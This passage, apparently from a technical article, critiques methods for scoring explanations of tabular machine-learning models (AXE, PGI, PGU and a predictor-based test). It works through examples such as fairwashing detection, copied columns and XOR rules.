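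The expertise in the car model is limited too. DEX's *Example*, the model's documentation page, describes it as small and "not meant to address the problem of car evaluation at any realistic level". The documented version has three levels of overall price, while the version the dataset came from has four, so the expert model has changed. The dataset also has no noise and no correlated columns.

The rule matches the expert knowledge only because the labels are the experts' own judgements. In most tables that matter, the label is an outcome, such as a loan default or a death, and experts don't know the rule that produced it.

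### Scoring an explanation without true features

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a test called AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation). It rewards an explanation for naming features that predict the model's output:

1. Take the *n* features with the largest absolute scores in the explanation of one row.
2. Ignore all the other columns.
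3. Find the *k* rows that are most similar in the remaining columns.
4. Use the model's predictions for those rows to guess its prediction for the explained row.
5. Repeat this for every row and calculate the share of correct guesses.

The test uses the model's predictions rather than the true labels, so the model's mistakes don't lower the explanation's score. The search in step 3 has to leave out the explained row. Otherwise the row's nearest neighbour would usually be itself, and with *k* = 1 almost every explanation would get a perfect score.

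In one example, a neural network predicts diabetes for a patient. Using four features and five neighbours, AXE scores SHAP's explanation at 1.0, Integrated Gradients at 0.8, LIME at 0.6 and the plain gradient at 0.4. The scores are all multiples of 0.2, so they seem to be the share of neighbours for which the network also predicted diabetes. SHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients would then come from a single neighbour. If the neighbours voted, as in the full procedure, the first three explanations would all lead to the correct guess. The example shows how AXE works, but it's very weak evidence that SHAP is better.

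### The case against a fixed standard

Rawal and colleagues base AXE on three principles. A measure of explanation quality should depend on the row and the model being explained (local contextualization and model relativism, respectively), but not on the model's behavior on rows unlike those in the data (on-manifold evaluation).

They argue that a fixed list of true features violates the first two, and their example is a model with two features and coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3. When an explanation reports contributions, the objection about the row is a good one against standards such as *OpenXAI*'s coefficients. With *x*₁ = 0.1 and *x*₂ = 2, for example, the contributions are 0.07 and 0.6, so the feature with the smaller coefficient contributes more.

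The argument about the model is weaker. The paper points out that measures based on top features, signs or ranks give the same score to every explanation in which both features are positive and *x*₁ is larger. Because these measures ignore magnitudes, the scores also stay the same if the coefficients change to 0.99 and 0.01, or to 0.99 and 0.98. Euclidean distance would distinguish these cases with the same fixed standard, and swapping the coefficients would change the rankings too.

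AXE is even less sensitive in this example. With *n* = 1, it depends only on which feature has the larger absolute score, so the explanations (0.7, 0.3), (0.51, 0.49) and (−0.7, 0.3) all score the same, although the last has a wrong sign. With *n* = 2, every explanation gets the same score. The paper suggests combining the results for all values of *n*, which accounts for the order of the features but still ignores the signs of their scores.

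In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) reuse the diabetes example and the coefficients to discuss how to choose between models that make similar predictions. They want explanations to reveal any differences in how such models work. AXE can help only if the models' predictions differ somewhere in the table, because it uses no other information about the models.

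### AXE against perturbation measures

The main alternatives to AXE are two measures that add random noise to features in a row. PGI (prediction gap on important feature perturbation) perturbs the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes, with a larger change being better. PGU (prediction gap on unimportant feature perturbation) perturbs the lowest-ranked features, and a smaller change is better.

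Rawal and colleagues object that such measures favour methods that work similarly to the measure. For example, measuring errors with one kind of noise makes LIME the best method by definition, and using extremely small noise makes the gradient the best. The test by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues has the same problem because of its one-step definition of importance. But the objection also applies to AXE, since a method that searched for the features with the best AXE score would win by definition.

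PGI also depends on the amount of noise. In a two-column example, the data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model predicts 1 if *x*₁ is above 0, whatever the value of *x*₂. For the row (2, 2), AXE is about 1.0 if the explanation is *x*₁ and 0.5 if it is *x*₂. PGI is always zero for *x*₂. For *x*₁ it is the chance that the noise pushes the value below zero, which is 16% if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and 0.003% if it has one of 0.5. A tester would probably see no difference between the explanations if there were too little noise, but too much noise produces rows that no longer resemble the data.

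In a larger test, the researchers tried to detect "fairwashing", which means hiding a model's discrimination behind harmless-looking explanations. They used models that decide by race or gender on real rows but switch to an irrelevant "foil" feature on the kind of artificial rows that LIME or SHAP create. They wrote explanations that named either the protected feature, a foil or some other column, and checked whether each measure scored the protected feature above the foils. The test covered ten models on data about credit, reoffending and crime. The last column below applies a stricter criterion to the paper's figures:

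| Measure | Protected feature above the foils | Protected feature above all the others too |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PGU | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

This is an advantage over PGI and PGU, but the test was easy for AXE. On real rows, the models' decisions depended only on the protected feature, so that column alone was almost certain to predict them. AXE scored it between 0.955 and 1.0, and scored the foils between 0.68 and 0.77, although the models didn't use the foils on those rows. If a model makes the same prediction for 70% of rows, always guessing that prediction scores 0.7, so these figures are hard to interpret without knowing the chance level.

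Rawal and colleagues also compared the measures on four datasets from *OpenXAI*. AXE gave broadly similar results with one, three, five or nine neighbours. PGI and PGU ranked randomly generated explanations surprisingly highly.

### Predicting the output without being used

The fairwashing test didn't include a column that closely tracks the protected one. If the credit data also listed each applicant's title, "Mr" or "Ms", an explanation based on title would score about as well as one based on gender. A lender could then hide the discrimination by citing title instead of gender, and AXE would not detect it.

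The earlier examples show when this happens. The scores below are for explanations that name a single feature, and give the share of similar rows with the same prediction:

| Example | Feature named | Does the model use it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied debt, model uses the bank's figure | Bank's figure | Yes | 1.0 |
| | Credit bureau's copy | No | 1.0 |
| OR rule, applicant meets both conditions | Either condition | Yes | 1.0 |
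| XOR rule | Either input | Yes | 0.5 |
| | An irrelevant column | No | 0.5 |
| Disease marker, reading of 0 | Sex | Yes | 0.5 |

AXE handles the OR rule well, because it accepts either sufficient feature. It can't detect the relevance of one XOR input on its own, but it gives a perfect score to an explanation that names both. No choice of *n* or *k* lets AXE distinguish the copied column from the original, because the two are identical in every row.

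The paper's two-column example shows the same weakness if the data contain only the clusters at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The model still does not use *x*₂, but *x*₂ now predicts its output perfectly, so AXE gives both explanations a score of 1.0. PGI gives *x*₂ a score of zero and, if there is enough noise, gives *x*₁ a positive score, so it identifies the feature the model uses.

AXE therefore implicitly treats the features statistically related to the model's output as the true ones. Haufe and colleagues have a similar association requirement, but theirs uses the real outcome instead of the model's prediction.

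A more recent proposal also avoids naming true features, but uses more of the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn an explanation into one curve per feature, add up the curves and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new rows. They fit only the overall level to the predictions. They argue that a flexible fitted predictor can recover information that the explanation doesn't contain. This objection applies to AXE, whose nearest-neighbour search takes only a list of columns from the explanation and gets everything else from the data.

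The XOR rule shows the difference. With the whole table as the baseline, the Shapley value of *f*₁ is 0.25 in half of the rows where *f*₁ equals 1 and −0.25 in the other half. These values average to zero, so the curve for *f*₁ is flat, as is the curve for *f*₂. The sum of the curves therefore cannot predict the rule's output, even though the Shapley values are exact. AXE has the opposite problem, since it would give a perfect score to an explanation that named both inputs but got every sign wrong.

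Selbæk and Hammer compared methods on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs. When features were independent, partial dependence plots did slightly better than SHAP, as their theory predicts. On real data with dependent features, SHAP did best. They also tested common quality measures by deliberately damaging explanations, and some of the measures gave the damaged versions better scores than the originals.

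However, their test can't solve the copied-column problem either, because the bank's and the credit bureau's figures are equal in every new row too. Changing only one figure would show which one the model uses, but it would also create a row unlike any in the table, and on-manifold evaluation excludes such rows.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict the model's decisions on ordinary applications can use either figure, but an applicant who gets an error corrected at the credit bureau needs to know whether the correction will change the model's output.
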